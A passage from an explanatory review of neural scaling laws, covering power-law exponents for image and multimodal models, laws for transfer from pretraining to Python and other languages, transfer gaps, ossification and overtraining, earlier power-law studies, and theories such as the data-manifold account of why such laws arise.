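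The fits predicted new results well. Yan and colleagues projected 46.39% classification accuracy for a compute budget five times larger than any they had used, and measured 46.41%. For image completion, they projected a distance of 244 from real pictures and measured 240.

The exponent rose with resolution for both tasks. In the 2020 fits, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75 and then fell to 0.65 as pictures grew from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels. If the newer trend continues, larger pictures will need larger models, and the old advice may be less wrong for large pictures than it was for text. However, Yan and colleagues tested no pictures larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

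Mixed data gave exponents closer to those of language. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, web documents with images, and plain text. Most of their designs use early fusion, in which one Transformer receives image patches and text together. In late fusion, a separate network processes the image first. They also tried sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

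The table collects these results. The exponents for 16 × 16 and 64 × 64 pictures are calculated from the model sizes that Yan and colleagues projected for larger compute budgets. Porian and colleagues cite the last figure from a study of MLPs, which are simpler networks without attention.

| Model and data | What the best model optimises | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 16 × 16 pictures | Classification | 0.46 |
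| Yan and colleagues, 16 × 16 pictures | Completion | 0.45 |
| Yan and colleagues, 32 × 32 pictures | Prediction loss | 0.55 |
| Yan and colleagues, 32 × 32 pictures | Classification | 0.56 |
| Yan and colleagues, 32 × 32 pictures | Completion | 0.49 |
| Yan and colleagues, 64 × 64 pictures | Classification | 0.66 |
| Yan and colleagues, 64 × 64 pictures | Completion | 0.58 |
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Loss on captioned pictures | 0.520 |
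| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Loss on plain text | 0.525 |
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Loss on documents with pictures | 0.532 |
| Shukor and colleagues, late fusion | Average loss | 0.636 |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse early fusion | Average loss | 0.361 |
| MLPs | Not comparable | 0.35 |

The multimodal exponents do not directly replace the 2020 figures for captioned pictures. Shukor and colleagues built models that take in pictures and text but produce only text, so their loss measures only how well a model predicts words. The October 2020 models also had to predict every colour value. Neither Shukor and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues measured video prediction or mathematics.

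The early-fusion exponent ranged from 0.518 to 0.582 depending on the mixture of training data. The model's design had a larger effect. Early and late fusion reached almost the same loss for the same compute, but the exponent averaged 0.53 for early fusion and 0.64 for late fusion. For sparse models it was only 0.36, counting just the parameters used for each token, so extra compute should go mainly into more data. A developer therefore cannot reuse the exponent from another kind of model, even one trained on the same data.

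## Transfer from pretraining to a new domain

Hernandez and colleagues studied how far pretraining can make up for a shortage of data, using ordinary text as the plentiful data and Python code as the scarce data.

### Three ways to learn Python

The team trained Transformers of many sizes. It trained some on Python from scratch, pretrained others on text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, and pretrained the rest on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages, mostly C, Java, JavaScript and C++. It then trained both pretrained groups on Python.

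The Python came from public GitHub repositories and totaled 22 billion characters, of which the team kept 3% for testing. They varied both the model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude, and ended each run when the test loss stopped improving.

Python overlaps with English but is not very similar to it. Programmers write comments and function names in English, but the code itself follows a formal grammar and consists of instructions for a machine. Hernandez and colleagues thought the pair was typical of the distant domains that people would want to transfer between in future, though they could imagine more distant pairs, such as English and mathematics.

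With a fixed amount of Python training data, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew, while models pretrained on text kept improving, though more slowly than they did with ample Python data.

### Measuring transfer in characters of code

To measure the benefit of pretraining, the team plotted test loss against the amount of Python data for each model size, with one curve for training from scratch and another for fine-tuning after pretraining. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss with one million characters of Python, and a model of the same size trained from scratch needs 50 million. The effective data transferred is the difference, 49 million characters.

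In the team's notation, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, D_T is the effective data transferred, and N is the number of parameters, not counting the token and position tables. The law is

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

with these constants:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10⁴ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 2.1 × 10⁵ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

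The team found this formula after some trial and error. Plotting the transferred data directly gave noisy lines, so they plotted the share of effective data that came from pretraining, D_T / (D_T + D_F), on axes that stretch out values near 0 and 1. For each amount of Python, the points fell close to a straight line, and the lines had almost the same slope. A second fit described how the lines shifted as the amount of Python changed.

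The law applies only when Python data is scarce. For each model size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python the model would need to come within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited data. They defined the low-data regime as anything up to a tenth of that amount. In this regime, the formula fitted well over more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data.

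"Scaling Laws for Transfer" treats α as a measure of how far the pretraining data are from the target, with a smaller value meaning closer. This fits the table, since other programming languages are closer to Python than English is. The distance can depend on direction, so α may not be the same from text to Python as from Python to text. The paper also suggests that β depends only on the model's architecture and the target, and reflects how well that architecture generalises on the target. The only evidence for this is that β came out the same for two pretraining datasets, one of which was half text.

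For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the law for text gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸

or about 140 million characters, some 470 times the fine-tuning data. The team read a value of roughly 1,000 times off its graph for the same case. A factor of two is not much in a fit that covers several orders of magnitude, but it shows that individual predictions are rough.

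For the mixture, the formula gives about 550 million characters, nearly four times the figure for text. The constant k is 11 times larger for the mixture, but α is smaller, so the advantage of pretraining on other code shrinks as the amount of Python grows.

### What a larger model is worth

A model with ten times the parameters gets 2.4 times (10^0.38) as much effective data from pretraining. Matching that increase without a larger model would take about 130 times as much Python data, which the team rounded to 100. This is a strong argument for using a larger model when data are expensive.

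The exchange rate between Python data and model size makes the gain sound larger than it is. A hundred times as much Python increases the transferred data only 2.3 times, so a much smaller increase in model size can match it. Increasing the transferred data tenfold through model size alone would take about 430 times as many parameters. If Python followed the same data law as text in the January study, 2.4 times as much data would lower the loss by about 8%.

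Pretraining also becomes less valuable as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. The ratio of transferred data to fine-tuning data falls as D_F^−0.82. In the example above, increasing the Python data from 300,000 to 3 million characters reduces the ratio from about 470 to about 72.

When Python data was scarce, fine-tuning also took less compute than training from scratch, not counting the compute used for pretraining. With 10 billion characters of Python, the best results for a given amount of compute were similar with and without pretraining. Excluding pretraining compute makes sense for someone who fine-tunes an existing model, but not for someone who must also pretrain it.

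### An extrapolation to GPT-3

Hernandez and colleagues also applied the formula to a model the size of GPT-3, using one character of Python to approximate having no Python data. They estimated that such a model, after pretraining on text, would predict Python as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. They also estimated that adding 300 characters of Python, about the length of a few examples in a prompt, would multiply the effective data by 2.8.

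With the mixture of text and code, the estimate was 4.1 billion characters, and 300 characters of examples raised it by a factor of 1.7. The mixture's advantage over text therefore fell from about 11 times with no examples to about 7 times with 300 characters. The team had expected the added code to improve learning from a few examples more than tenfold.

They offered this as a possible explanation of why large models learn from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 had scored 10 to 15 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with a few examples than with none. But they called the calculation speculative. It extends the fit by two orders of magnitude in model size and five in data, and it treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data, even though a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

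The formula also does not explain the most surprising thing about GPT-3, which was its ability to learn from examples when GPT-2 had shown little of this ability. The factor of 2.8 is 300^0.18, which does not depend on the number of parameters, so under the formula a small model would get the same proportional benefit from the examples.

Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python already in the web text. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. To test this, the team mixed a known 0.3% of Python into the pretraining text. If the Python already there had caused the whole effect, this should have roughly doubled the effective data. The effective data instead grew by a factor of 4.5, and the team concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from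 text.

The check is indirect, because the team did not count the Python already in the text. The result implies that each added character of Python was worth about 3.5 characters in training from scratch. If the stray Python was worth as much per character, less than 0.1% of the text would have been enough to explain the original result. Even then, the text would have been useful, because each character of Python was worth more than it is in training from scratch.

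The team acknowledged other limits. They measured transfer to only one target, with one architecture, and only for predicting the next token. They took their training settings from the language study and tried just a few other learning rates for fine-tuning. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate reached its maximum.

They also failed to find a good formula for the models trained from scratch. The transfer law therefore estimates the amount of Python data that pretraining replaces, but not the loss that the fine-tuned model will reach. The estimate also depends on how well the from-scratch models were tuned, because poor tuning would make pretraining look more valuable than it is.

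### Transfer between human languages

A smaller experiment in April 2021 applied the same measure to German, Spanish and Chinese. The models had between 3.3 and 124 million parameters and were first trained on English. This pretraining helped most with German, then with Spanish, and least with Chinese. As with Python, the benefit was greater for larger models and shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. For a model with 16 million parameters, the benefit lasted until about 100 million tokens of Spanish but only 10 million of Chinese.

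The order is plausible, since German is the closest relative of English among the three. But the tokenizer was designed for English and handled Chinese inefficiently, and the texts came from different sources. These factors could explain some of the gap between the languages. The results match the Python law in the direction of each effect, but they don't test its exponents.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied languages on a much larger scale, with 774 training runs and models of up to eight billion parameters. Just under half of the runs trained a model on several languages at once instead of one after another. Their formula starts from the Chinchilla law and replaces the amount of data with an effective amount:

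D_eff = D_target + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τ_other D_other

D_target is the amount of text in the language of interest. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the amounts of text in the three languages that most often appear alongside it in training, and D_other is the amount of everything else. Each τ is a fitted exchange rate. If τ₁ were 0.2, for example, five tokens of the first language would be worth one token of the target. The full formula also reduces the value of text that the model sees repeatedly.

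Longpre and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the loss for language mixtures they had left out of the fit. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The formula scored 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the Chinchilla law using only the target language's data. The formula's score fell to 0.66 without separate exchange rates for the three main languages, so it matters which languages the other data come from.

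They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others, using two-billion-parameter models trained on equal shares of two languages. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other results. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (−0.11). This supports Hernandez and colleagues' decision to treat the distance between two kinds of data as directional. The main exception was languages that shared a script and family, which tended to help each other about equally.

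Language pairs that shared a script transferred better, but their average score was still negative. A typical model trained on two languages therefore needed more text in the target language than a model trained only on that language. This penalty was smaller for larger models. Longpre and colleagues estimated that a developer could support four times as many languages, with no increase in loss, by using 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. Each language would then need 32% less text.

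### A gap that more pretraining cannot close

Hernandez and colleagues varied the model size and the fine-tuning data, but their law has no term for the amount of pretraining. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, investigated that amount using images. They pretrained networks on computer-generated scenes, for which the software supplies correct labels at no extra cost, and fine-tuned them on small sets of real photographs. Their formula is

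error = c × (p^−a + g) × f^−b

where p is the number of synthetic images, f is the number of real ones, and the other letters are fitted constants. As p grows, the term p^−a approaches zero but g remains. The part of the error that g leaves behind is called the transfer gap, because no amount of further pretraining on the same kind of images can remove it.

More real photographs still help, because f^−b multiplies the whole bracket. Mikami and colleagues connected this to their decision to fine-tune the entire network. In earlier theories, which assumed that part of the network was frozen, the errors from pretraining and fine-tuning added together, so neither kind of data could make up for a shortage of the other. The Google experiments on image classifiers also mostly used frozen networks, which may be one reason for their firm ceilings.

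The gap narrowed as the networks grew from 18 to 152 layers, roughly following a power law. This agrees with the Python result that larger models transfer more, although these networks were ResNets, not Transformers. Varying the lighting, background and number of objects in the scenes also narrowed the gap, but adding surface textures to the objects widened it. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned to recognise objects by texture and neglected their shape.

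A developer who measures a wide gap should therefore change the synthetic images, since more of the same kind will not help. The measurements are somewhat uncertain, because the team fixed one constant in advance to stabilize the fit and most experiments used no more than 64,000 synthetic images.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied nearly the same formula to language models:

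L = (A × p^−a + G) × f^−b + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the number of fine-tuning tokens, G sets the transfer gap and E is the irreducible loss. Barnett fine-tuned 15 pretraining checkpoints of one 2.8-billion-parameter model on each of five datasets. The last column of the table, calculated from the fits, shows how much loss the gap would leave after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens.

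| Fine-tuning data | G | b | E | Loss left by the gap, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 | 0.11 |

The encyclopedia contains biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote for the experiment, set in an invented world. Its gap is by far the widest, which makes sense because no other text describes that world. By the end of pretraining, the term A × p^−a for this dataset had fallen to about 0.05, while G was 2.57. According to the fit, training the same model for longer would have made almost no difference.

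The cat genome result is harder to interpret because the gap is narrow even though the genome is very different from the model's pretraining text. Barnett suggested that a genome has little structure for a model of this kind to learn, as the high irreducible loss indicates, so a model pretrained on text has little left to learn. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that pretraining prepared the model well or that there was little to learn, so it is not enough to show that the model would be useful in that domain.

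The estimates of G are also less certain than their narrow error margins suggest. In a test on the encyclopedia, Barnett fitted several formulas to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. The formula predicted equally well without E, so these data could not separate the irreducible loss from the gap. The fine-tuning sets held only 10 to 1,100 tokens, a couple of pages at most. Barnett tested only one model size, so it remains a conjecture that the gap closes as language models grow.

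Barnett did not test Hernandez and colleagues' law on the same data. In Barnett's gap formula, pretraining is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by a factor that does not depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, whereas in Hernandez and colleagues' Python law that factor falls steeply as the fine-tuning data grow. The gap formula has this property because, if the loss with pretraining and f₁ fine-tuning tokens equals the loss without pretraining and f₂ tokens, the constant E cancels and f₂ is f₁ times a number that depends only on the pretraining.

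The experiment with German, Spanish and Chinese favours the Python law here, since the benefit of pretraining on English shrank as the models got more text in the new language. The gap formula also fails when extended to a model with no pretraining, where the factor would be about 10¹⁶ with the constants for the encyclopedia. It is better suited to comparing different amounts of pretraining, which is how Barnett used it. No formula covering model size, pretraining data and fine-tuning data together has yet been validated on several domains.

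### From text to pictures

The transfer law describes transfer from English to Python, which are both text. A month after it came out, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) reported in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* that pretraining on text can also help with very different kinds of data. They took GPT-2, which was pretrained only on text, and froze the attention layers and most of the rest of the network. They then trained the remaining parts, about 0.1% of the parameters, on tasks such as recognising pictures, evaluating nested list operations and classifying proteins.

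The frozen model did about as well as Transformers fully trained on each task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it scored 72.1%, compared with 70.3% for a fully trained Transformer. Lu and colleagues suggested that a language model learns ways of processing sequences that work for any kind of data.

Four months later, *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the main comparison depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate for almost all their own runs, and it was close to the point where networks with no frozen layers start to fail. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of learning rates and chose the best one for each kind of model.

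| Model | List operations | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random values | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Fully trained, from random values | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Fully trained, pretrained on text | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The frozen models were clearly worse than the fully trained ones on every task except handwritten digits, where all four were close. Rothermel and colleagues also found errors in the code for the list task. The code cut off long problems and dropped the closing brackets, which made those problems impossible to solve.

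Text pretraining improved every frozen model. When the whole network was trained, it added almost six percentage points on the hardest image task but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 with larger patches or on the list task. These results show some transfer from text to images, but they do not show that a language model is already a general-purpose processor.

Some of the benefit may also have little to do with language. Lu and colleagues gave the network random weights with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. This recovered most of the gain on the list task and on handwritten digits, but did worse than ordinary random weights on CIFAR-10. They did not tune the learning rate for these tests, so the comparison has the same weakness as their main result.

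Neither paper measured effective data transferred, so we can't tell from them whether transfer to pictures follows a power law. They show that the choice of training settings can easily reverse a comparison between pretraining and training from scratch. This also matters for the Python law, because Hernandez and colleagues did not tune their models for code or fine-tuning.

### When pretraining gets in the way

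Pretraining made small models worse when they had plenty of Python to train on. Models with one million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python reached a lower loss when trained from scratch. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the amount of Python that should have brought them close to their best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights and left them unable to adapt.

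The transfer law cannot describe cases where pretraining hurts performance, because it always gives a positive amount of transferred data. The team thought better tuning might let the models recover from what was effectively a bad starting point, but did not try it. They also warned that large models might behave differently.

Longpre and colleagues later found a similar reversal in models with two billion parameters. In each of eight languages, they compared training from scratch with fine-tuning a model pretrained on many languages. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They had no clear explanation for the differences between languages.

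Even the earliest of these crossings came at 72 tokens per parameter, well past the Chinchilla ratio of 20, so a developer who follows that ratio would still do better to start from the existing model. The crossing comes later for larger models. The compute needed to reach it grew as N^1.65, so the number of tokens grew as N^0.65. A model ten times larger would benefit from pretraining for about 4.5 times as many tokens.

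More pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters whose developers published versions from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, scoring up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

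The published versions came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of pretraining. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

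Choosing the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task helped only in some cases. With long enough pretraining, the small models got worse at two of the classification tasks they had been fine-tuned on. After fine-tuning on Python, they got worse at predicting ordinary web text, but the researchers did not report a similar decline on Python. The decline on web text may not matter much in a model used only to write code, but it matters more in a general assistant, which has to keep its earlier abilities.

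This problem differs from ossification, though both can make a fine-tuned model worse. Hernandez and colleagues described weights that had become too rigid to absorb new data, whereas the weights in the 2025 experiments had become fragile, so changing them destroyed more of the earlier learning. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model had received far fewer tokens per parameter than the smaller one. It is therefore unclear from their experiments whether larger models avoid the problem or only develop it after more pretraining.

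## Power laws found by other groups, and explanations of them

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu had measured power laws in neural networks in four domains by 2017, before OpenAI did. In 2021, groups at Google and Amazon and an independent researcher found similar laws in networks with other designs and training methods. These results make it more likely that the power laws OpenAI found are real. They also suggest that power laws may be a common feature of learning from data, with no special connection to intelligence.

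### Before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained leading model designs in each domain on random subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, over two to three orders of magnitude. For image classification, the subsets ranged from one to 800 examples per ImageNet category. For each subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

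In every domain, error fell as a power law in the amount of data, but at very different rates. The exponent was 0.066 for next-word prediction and 0.35 for the loss on ImageNet. If those trends continued, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text but only about seven times as many images.

None of these networks was a Transformer. Changing the design or the training algorithm moved the line up or down but barely changed its slope. Two quite different recurrent networks gave word-prediction exponents within about 1% of each other. In models that predict the next character, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5%, but the exponent was 0.094 with one algorithm and 0.095 with the other. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent within a domain.

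The power law held for only part of the curve. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to level off eventually, but their real datasets were too small to reach that point.

By 2017, this work had already provided evidence that power laws were not limited to text. The October 2020 study added models that generate images and video, measurements against compute, and the use of nearly the same architecture in every domain.

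Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together. They used six image datasets and three text datasets, changed the number of parameters by a factor of about 4,000 in most cases, and changed the amount of data by a factor of 32 or 64. The core of their formula is

error ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and the other letters are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same three terms in the Chinchilla formula three years later. Rosenfeld and colleagues placed them inside a second function, which describes how a model moves from random guessing to the power law.

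They tested the formula by fitting it to small models and predicting the error of larger ones. For ImageNet, they used models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and the predictions for larger combinations of model and dataset size were off by 4.5% on average. A similar test on Wikipedia text gave an average error of 0.5%. Predictions were poor when the small models did barely better than guessing.

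Their exponents for that Wikipedia text were 0.74 for data and 0.56 for parameters, compared with 0.095 and 0.076 in the January 2020 study. The two sets are not comparable because this formula includes a large constant and the January fits have none.

### Results from 2021

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) relates the error rate on image recognition to training compute. The error followed a power law for over two orders of magnitude but flattened at both ends. For the largest models, the error was levelling off above zero, so the formula needs a constant. The smallest models did better than the power law predicts, because even a model with almost no training can get some pictures right by always naming the most common category.

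In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) of Amazon trained speech-processing networks with a predictive-coding loss, which measures how well a network predicts the speech signal itself. Scaling laws with an irreducible loss matched the results over two orders of magnitude in both model size and amount of data.

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used Transformers with an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The total number of parameters was not enough to predict the loss, because the encoder and decoder had different exponents. The formula becomes simpler if both grow in proportion, and *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) compares this simpler form to the laws for vision and for the models of October 2020. Ghorbani and colleagues also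 found that scaling depended strongly on where the text came from. Larger models reduced the loss when the target sentences were natural text rather than translations by a person or a machine.

The experiment least like OpenAI's used the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, without human games or text. A search through possible moves improves on the network's first choice, and the network then learns from the better play.

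Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and measured skill with Elo ratings, which are also used in competitive chess. The ratings came from about 700 million games between saved versions of the networks. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

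Compute could also go into searching more moves during a game. Increasing training compute tenfold reduced the search compute needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15. Performance improved without the sudden jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea, though Jones thought this could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

A steady gain in Elo with each tenfold increase in compute is a power law in playing strength rather than in loss. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength γ₁ beats one of strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), and an Elo rating is proportional to the logarithm of γ. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates the result this way and describes similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago. Since 400 Elo points correspond to ten times the strength, a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute gives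 an exponent of 1.25.

Jones compared the Hex results to a much simpler game, in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, close to what Jones measured in Hex. The random game has an exponent of exactly 1, or 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in draws. Jones said the resemblance could be a coincidence, but the example shows that a power law in playing strength can arise without any strategy.

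The table compares these studies. The exponents are not on a common scale, because they refer to different quantities and formulas.

| Study and task | Network | Training objective | Quantity measured | Relation to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, translation | Recurrent, with attention | Predict the translation | Share of wrong tokens | Data, exponent 0.13 |
| Hestness and colleagues, words | Recurrent | Predict the next word | Cross-entropy loss | Data, 0.066 |
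| Hestness and colleagues, pictures | ResNet | Name the category | Error rate | Data, 0.31 |
| Hestness and colleagues, speech | Mainly recurrent | Transcribe speech | Share of wrong characters | Data, 0.30 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet | Name the category | Error rate | Data, 0.75; parameters, 0.61; both inside a larger formula |
| *Scaling Vision Transformers* | Vision Transformer | Name the category | Error rate | Compute, power law plus a constant |
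| Droppo and Elibol, speech | Acoustic model | Predict the speech signal | Predictive-coding loss | Parameters and data, with an irreducible loss |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, translation | Encoder-decoder Transformer | Predict the translation | Cross-entropy loss | Different exponents for encoder and decoder |
| Jones, Hex | Up to eight layers of neurons | Win against itself | Playing strength | Compute, 1.25 |

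Several of these trends cover only about two orders of magnitude. Over such a range, many gently curving lines look straight on logarithmic axes, and including a constant in the formula lets it fit even more curves. The studies are therefore better evidence that performance improves smoothly and predictably with scale than that it follows an exact power law.

### Why power laws may be common

Even very simple learners produce power laws, as in the coin-tossing and token-counting examples of Cho and of Barkeshli and colleagues. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had already used a coin example in which the error falls with an exponent of 0.5. Real networks usually improve much more slowly, so a theory also has to explain why their exponents are so small.

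Between the first two OpenAI studies, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an explanation of the power laws in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. A picture may consist of thousands of numbers, but pictures of real things vary in far fewer ways, such as the position, angle and lighting of an object. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. In this account, a network divides the space of possibilities into small regions and uses its parameters to make a simple approximation in each.

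A smooth curve drawn with short straight lines makes a small example. Doubling the number of lines halves their length. The gap between each line and the curve shrinks with the square of the length, to a quarter, and the squared error falls to a sixteenth. On a surface, halving the width of every piece takes four times as many pieces, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. The loss therefore falls as

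L(N) ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

where N is the number of parameters. Cross-entropy follows the same rule, except that it approaches the entropy of the data and not zero.

The exponent is 4 with one dimension, 0.5 with eight, and about 0.076 with 53, which is the value Kaplan and colleagues measured for text. The formula also explains why the trends hold over such wide ranges. In 53 dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, times as many parameters. If performance changes smoothly over that one step, the line stays nearly straight for almost 16 orders of magnitude. If the dimension is a property of the data and the task, different architectures should have similar exponents, as Hestness and colleagues had found.

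Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial tasks whose dimension they could control. They created "teacher" networks with random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They measured the intrinsic dimension separately, from the distances between data points inside the trained students. These distances depend on the dimension. On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The measured dimension was very close to 4 divided by the exponent, as the theory predicts.

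They also combined a teacher of about three dimensions with one of about six. The measured dimension was close to the sum, but the exponent depended only on the larger of the two. The theory predicts this exponent because a student can learn the two parts separately, and the harder part determines how fast it improves. Results from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also agreed well with the formula.

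The theory did less well on text. For a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, not the predicted 53. Sharma and Kaplan noted that 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, since data with a simple structure can be easier to learn than their dimension suggests. But any measured dimension above 53 would have satisfied that limit, so the test was easy to pass. Their method of measuring dimension is also less reliable above about 20, and tokens from a single passage of text gave a value of only about 7.

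Later results widen the gap. The theory concerns the reducible loss, and in the Chinchilla fit this part of the loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.34. If the formula held exactly, that exponent would mean text has about 12 dimensions.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from model size to data. Sharma and Kaplan were co-authors, so this theory too comes partly from Kaplan, who worked on the OpenAI measurements. The paper distinguishes two kinds of scaling.

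In variance-limited scaling, one resource stays fixed while the other becomes very large, for example when a small model receives more and more data. The loss then approaches its final value with an exponent of 1, because random differences between training sets average out. This exponent does not depend on the dataset. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this for several datasets, architectures and loss functions. They tested the effect of more data on models of about 1,000 parameters, and the effect of network width with training sets of about 100 examples.

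In resolution-limited scaling, one resource is effectively unlimited and the other limits performance. This is closer to how developers train large models. More training examples reduce the distance between a new example and the nearest training example, but that distance shrinks slowly when the number of dimensions, d, is large, so the exponent is again proportional to 1/d.

Bahri and colleagues derived the power law in detail for simplified linear models. Suppose the importance of the features in the data falls as 1/i^(1+α), where i is a feature's rank. A model that has learned the first D features misses the rest, whose combined importance is proportional to D^−α. If α is 1, a model that has learned 1,000 features misses about a tenth as much as one that has learned 100. The loss then follows a power law because the data contain a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones.

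The resolution-limited prediction matched experiments with random teachers, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into broader groups, the exponent did not change, but adding noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on how they are categorized. The exponent also increased with the network's width, up to a point.

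*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) refines this account by showing that both kinds of scaling occur together. The exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is universal.

Researchers still do not agree on why large language models follow power laws. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three theories of resolution-limited scaling and calls the causes poorly understood. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) adds that researchers have neglected the training process. This omission is serious because the dispute over optimal model size showed how much training settings can affect a fitted exponent.

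### Curves that bend

A single power law cannot describe a double descent curve, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as scale increases. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses such curves as a hard test for extrapolation, and criticises the usual practice of predicting a single curve with no measure of uncertainty.

The flexible formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* joins several power laws smoothly. *RoboJEPA* uses a version with one break:

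L(C) = E + A × C^−α × (1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−βf)

E is the irreducible loss, C₁ is the compute at which the curve bends, and f determines how gradual the bend is. Well below C₁, the bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of α. Well above C₁, the exponent is α + β. If β is negative, the loss falls more slowly after the bend.

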